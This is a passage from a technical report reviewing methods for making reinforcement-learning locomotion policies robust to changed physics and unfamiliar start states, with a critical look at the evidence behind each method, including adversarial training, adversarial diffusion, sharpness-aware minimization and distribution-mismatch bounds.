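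An alternative to worst-case training is to estimate the actual physics. EPOpt can do this by running its policy on the target robot and giving more weight to the physics settings that best predict the recorded motion. In a test where the mass and friction were unknown and far from the values likely in training, the hopper stayed up after five episodes on the target, and its policy was good after eleven. TRPO would have needed more than 20,000 episodes starting from scratch. The target was a simulated hopper that differed only in those two constants, which is the easiest case for this method.

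### Training against an adversary

EPOpt needs a list of the constants that might change. Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, considered a complete list infeasible and trained a second policy, the adversary, to push the robot instead. Their method is known as RARL. With *μ* for the robot's policy and *ν* for the adversary, the objective is

$$\max_{\mu}\min_{\nu}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t}r(s_t,a^1_t,a^2_t)\right],\qquad a^1_t\sim\mu(s_t),\quad a^2_t\sim\nu(s_t)$$

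The robot's action *a*¹ is a set of motor commands, and the adversary's action *a*² is a set of forces. The adversary's reward is the negative of the robot's. TRPO alternately improves the robot's policy for some rounds against a fixed adversary and the adversary's policy against a fixed robot policy.

The adversary pushes the foot on Hopper, both feet on Walker2d, and both feet and the torso on HalfCheetah. The limit on its force plays a similar role to *ε* in EPOpt, since a stronger adversary makes the robot train on worse episodes.

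Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task with an adversary and 50 with ordinary TRPO, all on default physics, where the hopper's torso has a mass of 3.53. They then tested the policies with changed mass, friction or both. When the torso mass changed, the adversarially trained policies kept higher returns. When friction changed, the ordinary TRPO policies lost much of their return, and the adversarially trained ones lost less. When both changed, on Hopper and HalfCheetah, adversarial training gave higher returns for most combinations.

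This robustness came with little loss of performance on the default physics. The best adversarially trained policy scored 5,854 on Walker2d, compared with 5,418 for the best ordinary one. On Hopper, the best adversarially trained policy scored 3,590 and the best ordinary one 3,614.

### Why pushes can stand in for a heavier torso

It may seem odd that practice against pushes should help with a changed mass. Newton's second law gives the reason. If the leg pushes a torso of mass *m* upwards with force *F*, its acceleration *a* satisfies *ma* = *F* − *mg*. Adding a mass Δ*m* and rearranging gives

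$$ma=F-mg-\Delta m\,(a+g)$$

The heavier torso thus moves exactly as the original one would if a force of Δ*m*(*a* + *g*) pressed down on it. For one extra kilogram, that force is 9.8 N while the torso's speed is steady, about 20 N while it accelerates upwards at 10 m/s², and zero in free fall. A policy that withstands any downward push of up to 20 N on the torso can also carry the extra kilogram, as long as the torso's upward acceleration never exceeds 10 m/s².

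RARL's hopper adversary can't reproduce this force exactly because it pushes the foot. A force on the foot more closely matches a change in friction. Pinto and colleagues saw the adversary lift the foot while it was on the ground, which reduces its grip much as a slippery floor would. While the foot was in the air, the adversary pushed horizontally against the hopper's motion.

An adversary can also choose a new force at every step, while extra mass produces one fixed pattern of forces. Some of the forces the policy trains against may therefore not correspond to any change in mass or friction.

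### One adversary or several

Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020) argue in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* that a single adversary can leave a policy exploitable. Their example is a robot that walks east while an adversary blows wind from the north or the south. If the wind always comes from the north, the robot learns to lean north and may topple when the wind stops. An adversary that picks the direction at random at each step doesn't help much, because the gusts cancel out and the robot never has to prepare for a strong, steady wind from an unknown side.

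Their remedy is to train several adversaries from different random starting parameters and pick one at random for each episode. The total number of training steps stays the same. Each adversary adds its own signal, up to a quarter of the robot's maximum, to the motor commands instead of pushing the body.

The experiments tested PPO-trained policies on scaled torso mass and friction (0.7 to 1.3 times the default for Hopper, and wider ranges for the other robots). These tests were also used to choose training settings, so the evaluation includes a held-out set in which some body parts have high friction and others low. The last column of the table shows results for domain randomization, which trained directly on the range used in the first kind of test.

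| Robot and test | No adversary | One | Three | Five | Domain randomization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, scaled mass and friction | 1,182 | 1,094 | 2,039 | 2,021 | 2,662 |
| Hopper, held-out | 472 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 | 1,636 |
| HalfCheetah, scaled mass and friction | 5,659 | 5,593 | 5,912 | 6,323 | 3,864 |
| HalfCheetah, held-out | 5,592 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 | 3,656 |
| Ant, scaled mass and friction | 6,336 | 6,349 | 6,432 | 6,438 | 6,743 |
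| Ant, held-out | 2,908 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 | 3,613 |

If domain randomization is used as a rough specialist in the first Hopper test, the ordinary policy has a robustness gap of 1,480 points. Training against three adversaries closes 857 of those points, while training against one slightly widens the gap. On the held-out test, one adversary helps, but three help much more. For HalfCheetah and Ant, the gains from adversaries are at most 15%, and the held-out averages over ten seeds are reported without a spread, so the evidence for training against a population of adversaries comes mainly from Hopper.

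On HalfCheetah, domain randomization did worse than no special training. Vinitsky and colleagues found that it had favoured performance at very low friction over performance in the rest of the range. When they moved the friction range from 0.1–0.9 to 0.5–1.5, it became the most robust method.

Another experiment supports the wind argument. Policies trained against one adversary scored well against it but very badly against adversaries from other training runs. Policies trained against three did well against both their own adversaries and those from other runs. Adding more adversaries did not always help, since Hopper's held-out scores peaked at about three. Vinitsky and colleagues suspect that Pinto's single adversary worked better than theirs because Pinto's group chose by hand where it should push.

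### Adversarial herding

When adversaries are picked at random from a population, a robot spends much of its training on weak ones. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding*, Dong, Hsu and colleagues (2023) measure the robot's return against every adversary in a group, called a herd, and use only the *k* that give the lowest returns. They train those *k* adversaries further, then train the robot's policy against them. Averaging over *k* adversaries is meant to keep a single very harsh one from dominating training and making the policy overcautious.

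Dong's group proves that with *k* = 1 the ideal solution is the same as with a single adversary. Any benefit of using more adversaries must then come from an easier search. The paper also argues that a modest number of adversaries is enough, but its first theorem gives only a minimum number, which doesn't show that a small number is enough. A second theorem does give a sufficient number, assuming that randomly drawn adversaries land close to the worst one often enough.

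In their experiments, Dong and colleagues returned to forces on the body, used TRPO throughout, and reran the earlier methods themselves. They trained new adversaries against each finished policy, with ten random seeds, to find its worst case. They report normalized returns.

| Robot and test | No adversary | One (RARL) | Population | Herd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, undisturbed | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
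| Hopper, worst adversary | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| HalfCheetah, undisturbed | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| HalfCheetah, worst adversary | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.52 |
| Walker2d, undisturbed | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.84 |
| Walker2d, worst adversary | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.68 |

On Hopper, the worst adversary reduces the ordinary policy's return by 46%, compared with 32% for a policy trained with RARL, 17% with a population and 12% with a herd. On the other two robots, training against one adversary gives almost no protection. Some of the numbers are very uncertain. For example, the herd's undisturbed score on Walker2d has a spread of 0.44.

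These tests use pushes chosen to hurt performance, much like those in the herd method's training. When mass and friction changed, the herd method did clearly better than the other methods on Hopper and HalfCheetah, but was only competitive on Walker2d.

### Adversarial diffusion

Foffano, Russo and Proutiere (2025), in *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, train on bad episodes without varying the physics or training an adversary to push. They start from a second way of writing CVaR. With *Z* for the return of an episode,

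$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\epsilon=\min_{\xi}\;\mathbb{E}[\xi Z],\qquad 0\le\xi\le\tfrac1\epsilon,\quad\mathbb{E}[\xi]=1$$

The weight *ξ* sets how much each episode counts. In the example with ten episodes and *ε* = 0.2, no weight can exceed 5. The most harmful weights are 5 for each of the two worst episodes and 0 for the rest, and the weighted average is again (5 × 700 + 5 × 1,100)/10 = 900. Training on the worst fraction is therefore also a game against an opponent, which can make bad episodes up to 1/*ε* times as common.

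In the new method, this opponent is a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into realistic data through many small corrections. Here it generates ten-step sequences of the robot's motion. At each correction, the method also nudges the sequence towards a lower predicted return, by an amount meant to keep the weights below 1/*ε*. The policy then trains on these generated sequences, which go badly but, according to the model, are plausible under the default physics.

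Foffano and colleagues trained each algorithm for 1.5 million steps and compared the policies on default and changed physics. The table lists some methods' scores on the default physics. M2TD3 is a variant of TD3 that trains on the worst physics in a given range.

| Method | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial diffusion | 3,280 | 4,126 | 4,358 |
| Same model without the adversarial nudge | 3,347 | 3,879 | 3,489 |
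| M2TD3 | 362 | 3,117 | 2,948 |
| PPO with domain randomization | 2,316 | 2,429 | 2,385 |
| PPO | 2,999 | 2,408 | 1,894 |
| TRPO | 3,270 | 2,015 | 3,091 |

When mass, friction or gravity changed, adversarial diffusion matched or beat the other methods in most tests. Foffano and colleagues also found ordinary PPO and TRPO "surprisingly stable", which they suggest is due to a well-tuned software library. If so, poor baselines may explain some of the brittleness in earlier papers, and some of the reported gains from worst-case training would shrink against better baselines.

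The length of training is another possible reason. The hoppers that fell at slightly different masses in 2016 had trained on 36,000 episodes of up to 1,000 steps each, possibly more than twenty times the 2025 budget. When Foffano and colleagues doubled that budget to 3 million steps, TRPO became less robust on Hopper, and so did PPO with domain randomization on Hopper and Walker2d. They attributed this to overfitting to the training environment. Testing one policy on changed physics at many points during training would show whether it becomes more brittle as it trains.

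Adversarial diffusion takes far more computation than competing methods. Training took 3 days and 20 hours on a cluster node with a high-end GPU, compared with half an hour on a laptop for PPO. Its advantage also shrank under some extreme changes, possibly because the model only generates motions that are plausible under the default physics.

### Overcautious policies

A policy prepared for the worst may do worse in ordinary conditions. The pendulum from earlier in the report shows this exactly. Suppose that the mass can be anything from 1 kg to *M* kg, and that a good policy uses little squared torque to recover from a small lean. The heaviest mass needs the most effort, so the best worst-case policy is simply the specialist for *M*. Compared with the specialist for 1 kg, it spends

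$$\frac{M^2}{2M-1}$$

times as much squared torque on a 1 kg pendulum. For a range up to 2.5 kg, the factor is 1.56. This buys something real, since the 1 kg specialist lets a 2.5 kg pendulum fall. But for a range up to 5 kg, the factor is 2.8, and if no such pendulum ever turns up, the extra effort is wasted.

The locomotion results are mixed on whether robustness reduces performance. EPOpt lost 5% of its mean return at *ε* = 0.1, while RARL and adversarial diffusion lost little or nothing on default physics. Abdullah, Ren and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Robust Reinforcement Learning*, found a trade-off between robustness and peak performance on Hopper and Walker2d. Their method trains on the worst physics within a set distance of the default, measured by how far the predicted next states move. A larger distance let the policy work across a wider range of physics. As with the pendulum,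 how much performance drops depends on how wide a range the experimenter chooses.

### Unstable training

Alternating between two learners is harder than training one. Pinto and colleagues warn that very strong forces make learning unstable, and that an unreasonably strong adversary can always stop the robot from succeeding. Zouitine and colleagues point out that training can also settle where neither side gains from a small change, even though the result does not solve the max-min problem. The robot's policy would then seem fully trained but still have a weakness that a different adversary could exploit. Policies that failed against adversaries from other training runs fit this description.

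*Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method Focusing on Worst-Case Robustness to Model Misspecification* (2022), which introduced M2TD3, predicts that RARL will be unstable for another reason. RARL's critic isn't given the adversary's current behavior, so the same state and command seem to lead to different results as training goes on. M2TD3 avoids this by giving the critic the physical constants as an input. It was still unreliable when others ran it, as its score of 362 on Hopper shows.

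### Few constants, and rivals as testers

Most of these papers vary only a few physical constants. The tests of RARL, populations and herds mainly vary torso mass and friction, and the main tests by Zouitine and colleagues vary one to three constants per robot. A real robot can differ from its simulator in dozens of ways at once. Random sampling also becomes less efficient at finding failures as more constants vary. If a hopper fails only when three constants are all in the worst tenth of their ranges, only one random draw in a thousand will reveal the failure, on average.

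The main exception is a test by Abdullah and colleagues. They trained policies on varied friction and torso density, then tested them on 1,000 robots with all 11 of Hopper's constants changed, or all 21 of HalfCheetah's. Hopper returns clustered around 3,000, against about 1,000 for PPO. Varying all the constants during training raised the returns further. Their method searches for the worst physics by following estimated gradients, which they expect to work better than sampling when many constants vary. They did not compare it with EPOpt because they found no public code and did not write their own.

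They also complain that papers on robust methods rarely compare them with each other, and instead show that they beat standard algorithms, which never trained for robustness. In their own tests, RARL did better than some newer methods. Later papers do include robust rivals, but whoever proposes a new method usually runs the old ones too, and has more reason to tune the new one. When Dong's group ran the population method with a different learning algorithm and a different kind of adversary, it scored only 0.43 on undisturbed Walker2d, half the score of an ordinary policy. Vinitsky's group had not tested the method on that robot.

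Results for M2TD3 can differ widely between papers. *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* treats it as the state of the art and reports results after 4 or 5 million steps, depending on the number of varied constants. At that point, a version of the paper's own method that searches a grid for the worst physics beats M2TD3 by a factor of 2.04 on average. In the adversarial-diffusion paper, M2TD3 trained for 1.5 million steps. With 3 million, it was still stuck on Hopper, but on Walker2d it overtook adversarial diffusion when the physics changed.

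Fewer tests come from researchers who aren't proposing a method of their own. Packer and colleagues got mixed results when they tried EPOpt on a wider set of tasks. *Robust Gymnasium* argues that robust methods are often evaluated on one-off tests that may be fitted to the method, and it compares standard and robust algorithms on common tasks. It can disturb the sensor readings, the commands or the physics, for example by lengthening a torso from 0.3 to 0.5. Existing algorithms, including the robust ones, often fell short on the harder tasks even when only one of these was disturbed.

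## Why do policies fail away from the states they were trained on?

Many of these failures are puzzling because a Markov decision process with discounted rewards has at least one policy that is optimal from every state. *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade and Langford, 2002) and *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) both rely on this basic theorem. Such a policy would hop as well as possible from an upright pose and get up as well as possible from the ground, so the choice of training starts should not matter.

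However, the theorem guarantees only that such a policy exists. Many other policies earn the same return from the training starts because they differ from it only in states that those starts never lead to. For example, a policy that can get up after a fall and one that would lie still can both score perfectly from upright starts. The theorem also assumes that any policy can be chosen, but a linear policy or a small network may be unable to represent the best one. Kakade and Langford warn that within a restricted class, the best policy for one set of starts may do poorly from another.

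Theory and practice also differ for tampered sensor readings. According to *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025), a policy can in theory be both optimal and robust to such tampering, but the two goals conflict in practical training.

### Rarely visited states

Policy-gradient methods learn most about the states they visit most. For a policy *π* and start-state distribution *ρ*, the share of discounted time spent in state *s* is

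$$d^{\pi}_{\rho}(s)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,\Pr(s_t=s)$$

where *γ*, the discount factor, is below 1. The simplest policy to analyse has a separate adjustable number *θ*(*s*, *a*) for every action in every state. Its gradient is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial\theta_{s,a}}=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\;d^{\pi}_{\rho}(s)\;\pi(a\mid s)\;A^{\pi}(s,a)$$

Here *A* is the advantage of action *a* in that state. If two states have the same advantages and action probabilities, but the policy spends 50% of its time in one and 0.1% in the other, the first gets an update 500 times as large. Agarwal and colleagues compare this to a lower learning rate for the rare state. A state the policy never visits gets no update.

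A network or a linear policy shares its parameters across states, so improving its commands in the states it visits also changes its commands in unvisited states. No reward from the unvisited states corrects those side effects.

Learning can also make useful states rarer. In Kakade and Langford's example with two states, *i* and *j*, the policy initially spends 80% of its time in *i* and 20% in *j*. Learning makes the policy more likely to stay in *i*, so it visits *j* less, although it still has something to learn there. The share of time in *j* falls as low as one part in ten million, and the average reward plateaus for a long time. Something similar may happen when a hopper is trained. Early policies stumble often and so practice recovering, whereas a good policy rarely stumbles. This could explain why some of the policies that Foffano and colleagues trained for longer became less robust,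 although their experiment did not track how often the policies visited each state.

A flat learning curve is weak evidence that a policy has nothing left to learn. Agarwal and colleagues prove that a policy can have a near-zero gradient and still be far from optimal. In their example, a chain of states has a reward only at the far end, and the policy has less than a one-in-four chance of taking the correct action in each state. With 602 states, their formulas put the gradient below 10⁻⁷¹, even though the policy's return is at least 75 points below the best possible. Getting up from the ground is a similar problem if only running is rewarded, because the policy must make many correct movements in a row before it receives any reward.

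The gradient formula describes methods such as PPO. TD3 and SAC learn from stored experience, so they weight states by how often past policies visited them. But in the relay test, Lan and colleagues found that keeping all the old data lowered SAC's failure rate only slightly, whereas also restarting episodes from selected old states lowered it sharply. This is good evidence that the states a policy visits in training affect how often it fails, because the experiment changed those states and kept the robot and the physics the same. It also suggests that the current policy has to act in the old states itself.

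### States removed by termination

A termination condition excludes some states from training entirely. On Hopper, the episode ends once the torso leans more than 11 degrees, so the policy never acts beyond that angle. It can learn from the lost survival bonus that leaning too far is bad, but it gets no data on what to do next.

Rajeswaran and colleagues call the resulting policies "trajectory centric", meaning they work only near the motions they were trained on. Their walker moved very well when it started upright and close to its normal gait, but a small disturbance could make it fall, and it could not get up. Their swimmer could not turn back after they changed its heading. Swimmer has no termination condition, so ending training episodes early can't be the only cause. Its training episodes all begin with nearly the same heading, so the policy has little reason to learn to turn.

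### The distribution mismatch coefficient

Agarwal and colleagues turn the role of visits into a bound on how much a policy can lose. Let *ρ*₀ be the training starts, *ρ*′ the test starts, *π* the trained policy and *π*\* a policy that is optimal from every state. The physics stays the same, so *φ* drops out of the notation, and *J* is now the discounted return. Then

$$J(\pi^*;\rho')-J(\pi;\rho')\;\le\;\max_s\frac{d^{\pi^*}_{\rho'}(s)}{d^{\pi}_{\rho_0}(s)}\;\times\;\max_{\bar\pi}\,(\bar\pi-\pi)^{\top}\nabla_{\pi}J(\pi;\rho_0)$$

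The left side is the number of points the trained policy loses on the test starts, compared with the best possible policy. The fraction compares how much time the best policy would spend in each state during the test with how much time the trained policy spends there in training. Its largest value over all states is one form of the distribution mismatch coefficient. (Agarwal and colleagues use the name for a looser version, which has the start distribution *ρ*₀ itself in the denominator and brings in an extra factor of 1/(1 − *γ*).)

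The last factor measures the improvement still available from the training gradient, as the rate at which the training return would rise if *π* began to shift towards the best choice of *π̄*. Here *π̄* can be any other policy, and the gradient ∇ is taken with respect to the action probabilities of *π*.

Suppose a robot spends 0.1% of its training time lying prone, and treat all prone states as one. Let the reward be at most 1 per step and *γ* = 0.99, so no return can exceed 100. The test starts the robot prone, and the best policy needs 50 steps to get up. Under that policy, the robot spends 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 39.5%, of its discounted time prone, so the coefficient is 0.395/0.001 = 395. If getting up took much longer, the coefficient would approach 1,000. Treating the prone states separately could raise the coefficient but not lower it, because at least one state must have a ratio as high as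 the ratio of the totals.

If the last factor is 0.2, the policy looks almost perfect in training. If it visits nearly the same states as the best policy, the coefficient for the training starts is near 1, so the loss is at most about 0.2 points out of 100. From prone starts, the same bound allows a loss of up to 79 points.

*On the Convergence Rates of Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) points out that the coefficient is also asymmetric. If the robot had spent half its training time prone and half upright, the coefficient for an upright test would be at most 2, again treating each group as a single state.

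The bound limits the loss but does not predict it. A policy that happens to get up well loses nothing, even with a coefficient of 395. Under Hopper's default rules, the policy never acts in a prone state, so the coefficient for prone starts is infinite and the bound gives no limit. The looser version is infinite even for Hopper's ordinary test, because a good hopper soon leaves the tiny region of starting poses. Trained policies still do well on that test. The proof also assumes a finite number of states and a separate set of action probabilities for each, assumptions that no locomotion policy meets.

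Not every learning rule weights states by how often the policy visits them. For a policy with separate parameters for each state, Agarwal and colleagues prove that the natural gradient reaches a near-optimal policy at a speed that doesn't depend on the distribution mismatch coefficient, because the inverse of the Fisher matrix cancels the visit frequencies. The proof assumes exact gradients and excludes states that no policy can reach from the start states.

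This helps much less when states share parameters. A linear hopper policy uses the same 36 parameters in every state, and its Fisher matrix is an average over the visited states, so common states still dominate the update. In a related guarantee for policies with shared parameters, the coefficient reappears and multiplies the approximation error, the error left by the best fit the parameters allow. This fits the results of Rajeswaran and colleagues, who trained with the natural gradient and still got brittle policies.

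### The linear quadratic regulator

In the linear quadratic regulator, training from a narrow range of starts can be harmless. Razin, Alexander and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Bias of Policy Gradient in Linear Quadratic Control*, describe the standard case, in which control effort has a cost and the training starts span the state space, meaning that every state is a weighted sum of them. Only one linear policy then minimizes the training cost, and it is optimal from every start.

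For the 1 kg pendulum, ideal training on leans and velocities within ±0.005 would give the same weights, 19.6 and 6.26, as training within ±0.1. In the linearized model, the right torque is proportional to the lean, so small leans are enough for the policy to learn the weights.

However, the directions of the starts do matter. Suppose every training episode begins with the pendulum leaning at some angle *θ* and already swinging back at 3.13*θ* per second, so that it coasts to upright without any torque. A policy with both weights at zero is optimal for these starts. The policy with weights 19.6 and 6.26 is also optimal, because its two terms cancel all along this path, so both policies get the same training score. From almost any other start, the first policy lets the pendulum fall, while the second brings it back if the motor is strong enough.

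Razin and colleagues studied which of the tied policies gradient descent finds. In their main setting, the training cost does not penalize control and the training starts do not span the state space, so infinitely many linear policies minimize that cost. Learning begins with all weights at zero. Extrapolation to unseen starts then depends on whether the system's own motion carries it from the training starts into new directions. If it doesn't, the learned policy does not extrapolate. The learned policy extrapolates perfectly in one specially constructed system and, on average, partially in randomly generated systems. They report similar behaviour in experiments with nonlinear systems and neural networks.

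The theorem about one optimal policy does not extend to changed physics, because it covers only a single setting of the physical constants. A 2.5 kg pendulum needs larger policy weights than a 1 kg one, and training on the lighter pendulum from every possible start would not find them. On Hopper, the policy can't read the mass from its sensors, so there may be no policy that reacts only to the current readings and is optimal at every mass.

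### What makes locomotion different

Near upright, a hopper may behave much like a regulator, but further from upright, contacts with the ground change the equations of motion. When the foot is on the ground, straightening the knee lifts the torso, but in the air the same torque mostly swings the leg. Correct responses in these two situations give little guidance on how to control a hopper lying on its side. The hopper also has six degrees of freedom but only three motors, so it can't correct its torso's position and tilt directly and has to push against the ground instead.

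Torque limits can make the right action the opposite of the one a policy learned. A hanging pendulum with a weak motor must swing back and forth to build up speed, which sometimes means pushing away from upright. A policy that learned only to correct small leans would push steadily towards upright and never reach it.

Falling adds an abrupt change in reward. In the regulator, the cost grows smoothly with distance from upright, so even a large error provides data. On Hopper, a slightly larger lean can end the episode and eliminate all later reward.

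Neither Razin and colleagues nor Rajeswaran and colleagues removed contacts, torque limits and falls one at a time, so their experiments can't show which of these matters most.

### Network size and simulator flaws

The linear policies of Rajeswaran and colleagues were brittle, so brittleness does not require a large network. Extra parameters could still make it worse in some cases by letting a deep network memorize a motion instead of learning to balance. Memorization can happen, as in the throwing arm trained on a single random seed.

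Policies may also fail because they exploit the simulator's simplified contacts, as Recht suspects. This can't explain most failures from unfamiliar starts, since policies often failed in the relay test, which used the same simulator and contact model as training. Exploiting contacts is a more plausible cause of failures when friction changes or a policy moves to a real robot.

### Sharp optima

A policy might also be fragile because its parameters sit on a narrow peak, where small changes to the weights cause a large loss of return. Lee and Yoon (2025), in *Flat Reward in Policy Parameter Space Implies Robust Reinforcement Learning*, tested this by combining PPO with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM). Each update has four steps:

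1. Compute the direction in which a change to the weights would reduce the return fastest.
2. Move the weights a small distance in that direction.
3. Compute the usual improvement gradient at this worse point.
4. Apply that gradient to the original weights.

This favours weights that still earn high returns when they are changed slightly. Lee and Yoon trained each method with five random seeds on the default physics and then changed the robots. The table shows returns before and after they made the torso 20% heavier. Sharpness is the largest curvature of the return surface around the trained weights. RARL is Pinto and colleagues' adversarial method.

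| Task | Sharpness, PPO | Sharpness, SAM+PPO | PPO | SAM+PPO | RARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 15,193 | 276 | 4,837 → 3,865 | 6,562 → 6,210 | 6,561 → 6,016 |
| Hopper | 131 | 81 | 3,215 → 1,556 | 3,499 → 3,508 | 3,136 → 3,078 |
| Walker2d | 7,240 | 272 | 4,957 → 782 | 5,205 → 5,284 | 4,393 → 4,343 |

The heavier robots are still controllable. With SAM+PPO as a substitute for a specialist, PPO's robustness gap is 1,952 points on Hopper and 4,502 on Walker2d. SAM+PPO's score also fell less than PPO's when Lee and Yoon added noise to the commands.

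Since PPO and SAM+PPO used the same training settings apart from SAM, the experiment shows that SAM caused the improvement, but not that flatness did. SAM also raised the scores on default physics, by 1,725 points on HalfCheetah, so some of the benefit may come from better training. The gains in robustness also don't follow the changes in sharpness. On HalfCheetah, sharpness fell by a factor of 55 and the loss from the heavier torso shrank from 972 points to 352. On Hopper, sharpness fell by only 38%, yet a loss of 1,659 points disappeared. Three tasks with different reward scales are too few to rule out a link, but they provide little support for a simple one. RARL was almost as robust to the heavier torso as SAM+PPO, but Lee and Yoon did not measure its sharpness.

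Their theory is narrower than the title suggests. It connects flatness to errors in the commands, and they describe the extension to changed physics as informal. Even for command errors, their proposition gives an upper limit on the error that a flat optimum tolerates, but guaranteeing robustness would require a lower limit. The proposition also assumes that the return stays exactly constant near the optimum. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) relaxes that assumption in work on language models.

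### Chaotic motion

The last candidate is chaos, in which tiny differences between two motions grow exponentially but the motions stay within a bounded region. The standard measure is the largest Lyapunov exponent:

$$\lambda_1=\lim_{t\to\infty}\;\lim_{\hat s_0\to s_0}\frac1t\ln\frac{|s_t-\hat s_t|}{|s_0-\hat s_0|}$$

Here *s_t* and *ŝ_t* are the states of two runs that begin almost identically. The runs converge if the exponent is negative and separate if it is positive.

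Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, estimated the exponents of trained SAC, TD3 and Dreamer V3 policies, using three seeds per task, on tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, where every episode lasted 1,000 steps. (Dreamer V3 learns a model of its surroundings and trains the policy on the model's predictions.) All three algorithms produced chaotic motion on the walker and cheetah tasks. In one example with SAC, changing the walker's initial torso angle by 0.0005 degrees led to clearly different motions after 50 steps, and the total reward varied substantially.

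Young and Pugeault compared these policies with a controller that takes no action, which had an exponent of zero. They conclude that deep networks directly affect stability. But a walker without motor commands collapses and lies still, so its motion is unlikely to become chaotic. The comparison therefore can't show whether deep networks are more chaotic than other controllers that keep the robot moving. Testing linear policies would have helped, but the study did not include them.

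A chaotic policy can also score well. Dreamer's Lyapunov exponent on Walker Stand was 0.169 per step, so small differences in state doubled about every four steps. The policy still scored 973 out of a possible 1,000, because two walkers can sway at different moments and both stay upright.

To test a remedy, Young and Pugeault had Dreamer's model predict the same future three times and penalized the policy for differences between the predictions. They then tested the policies with random sensor noise that was absent from training.

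| Task | Exponent, ordinary Dreamer | Exponent, with penalty | Effect of penalty under sensor noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole Balance | 0.025 | 0.023 | better |
| Cartpole Swingup | 0.015 | 0.024 | better |
| Walker Stand | 0.169 | 0.065 | similar |
| Walker Walk | 0.161 | 0.141 | better |
| Walker Run | 0.135 | 0.111 | better |
| Cheetah Run | 0.034 | 0.028 | similar |

In a controlled comparison, adding the penalty to training improved performance under noise on four of the six tasks, but the changes in the exponents do not explain which tasks improved. Walker Stand's exponent fell by far the most, with no clear gain in reward, while Cartpole Swingup's reward rose even though its exponent also rose. The penalty may have helped in another way, perhaps by steering the policy towards states that the model could predict well. With three seeds, some of the differences may also be due to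 chance.

Young and Pugeault did not change the physics or make large changes to the starting pose. A Lyapunov exponent describes how tiny differences grow or shrink, so it can be negative even when a larger difference would make the policy fail. The 1 kg pendulum has a negative exponent near upright because its policy shrinks every small lean, but it still falls when released from rest at 0.21 radians because the motor is too weak to bring it back.

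## Does training from a wider range of start states help?

The bound from the previous section gives a rough idea of how much a wider range of training start states could help. The robot in that section's example spent 0.1% of its training time prone and could lose up to 79 points out of 100 in a test that started prone. If the robot instead starts prone in half of its training episodes and takes at least 50 steps to get up, it spends almost 20% of its discounted training time prone, and the mismatch coefficient falls from 395 to about 2. If the last factor in the bound is still 0.2, the policy can lose at most 0.4 points.

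That "if" matters, because a task that includes getting up is harder to learn, and training may stop further from the optimum.

### Walkers that start on the ground

Rajeswaran and colleagues tried wider starts in the second half of their 2017 paper. They changed several other things at the same time.

| Task | Training starts | Change to the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | heading up to 90° to either side | none |
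| Ant | heading up to 90° to either side | motor gearing, mass |
| Hopper | lying on the ground in about half of episodes | motor gearing |
| Walker2d | lying on the ground in about half of episodes | motor gearing, mass |
| HalfCheetah | unchanged | mass |

Gearing sets how much torque a given command produces. The researchers also removed the termination conditions and reshaped the rewards to get more natural gaits. For Hopper and Walker2d, the reward at each step has the form

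$$r=v_x-w_h\,(p_z-p_z^{\text{des}})^2-w_a\lVert a\rVert^2$$

where *v_x* is forward speed, *p_z* the height of the torso, *p_z*^des the desired height and *a* the command. The weights *w* are constants. For Swimmer, a penalty on the heading error replaces the one on height:

$$r=v_x-w_\theta\,|\theta-\theta^{\text{des}}|-w_a\lVert a\rVert^2$$

The height penalty lowers a fallen robot's reward at every step until it raises its torso, so getting up increases its total reward even before it moves forward.

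On the modified Walker2d, Rajeswaran and colleagues compared a linear policy with RBF policies that used 100, 300 or 500 random Fourier features, each over five seeds. The policy with 500 features did best. The linear policy walked less efficiently and had trouble getting up. The researchers think the larger policies scored higher mostly because they got up faster.

### The push test

To find out what the wider starts contributed, they compared three training setups:

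- **With termination:** the robot starts upright, and a fall ends the episode.
- **Without termination:** the robot still starts upright, but the episode continues after a fall.
- **Diverse starts:** falls don't end the episode, and the robot starts from the wider range of states.

Every test began from the same positions and velocities. A force then pushed the hopper or walker along its direction of travel for 0.5 seconds. The swimmer, which has no termination condition and so only two setups, was instead turned by up to 90 degrees. The score was the distance travelled. Training included no pushes, so any ability to recover had to come from the states the policy had visited.

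Beyond a certain size of disturbance, most policies trained with termination stopped moving. Training from diverse start states gave the best results overall, followed by training without termination. The RBF hopper trained without termination recovered well when it fell forwards but never when it fell backwards. Rajeswaran and colleagues explain that a hopper learning to push itself forward mostly falls forward, so it had only practised getting up from that side.

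Comparing diverse starts with the setup without termination isolates the effect of the starts. By that comparison, the starts account for the hopper's recovery from backward falls, while its forward recoveries needed only the removal of termination. The setup with termination is a poor baseline for this because its termination rule also differs. Swimmer avoids this confound, since its body did not change and its episodes never ended early. However, the test does not separate the effects of the new rewards, masses and gearing, which may have made recovery easier for every policy.

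The benefit of training from diverse starts varied by policy. The linear walker covered a consistent distance across the range of pushes, but never went far. The linear hopper stood still when pushed gently. This is a failure if the test measures distance, although the robot kept its balance.

The paper and its conference abstract differ slightly on which policies were brittle. In the abstract, Rajeswaran and colleagues call network, linear and RBF policies all "remarkably brittle" under standard training. In the text, they write that RBF policies generally did better than linear ones in the push test. Both statements could be true if RBF policies do better mainly after training on diverse starts. The push test compared only linear and RBF policies, though, so it provides no evidence about networks.

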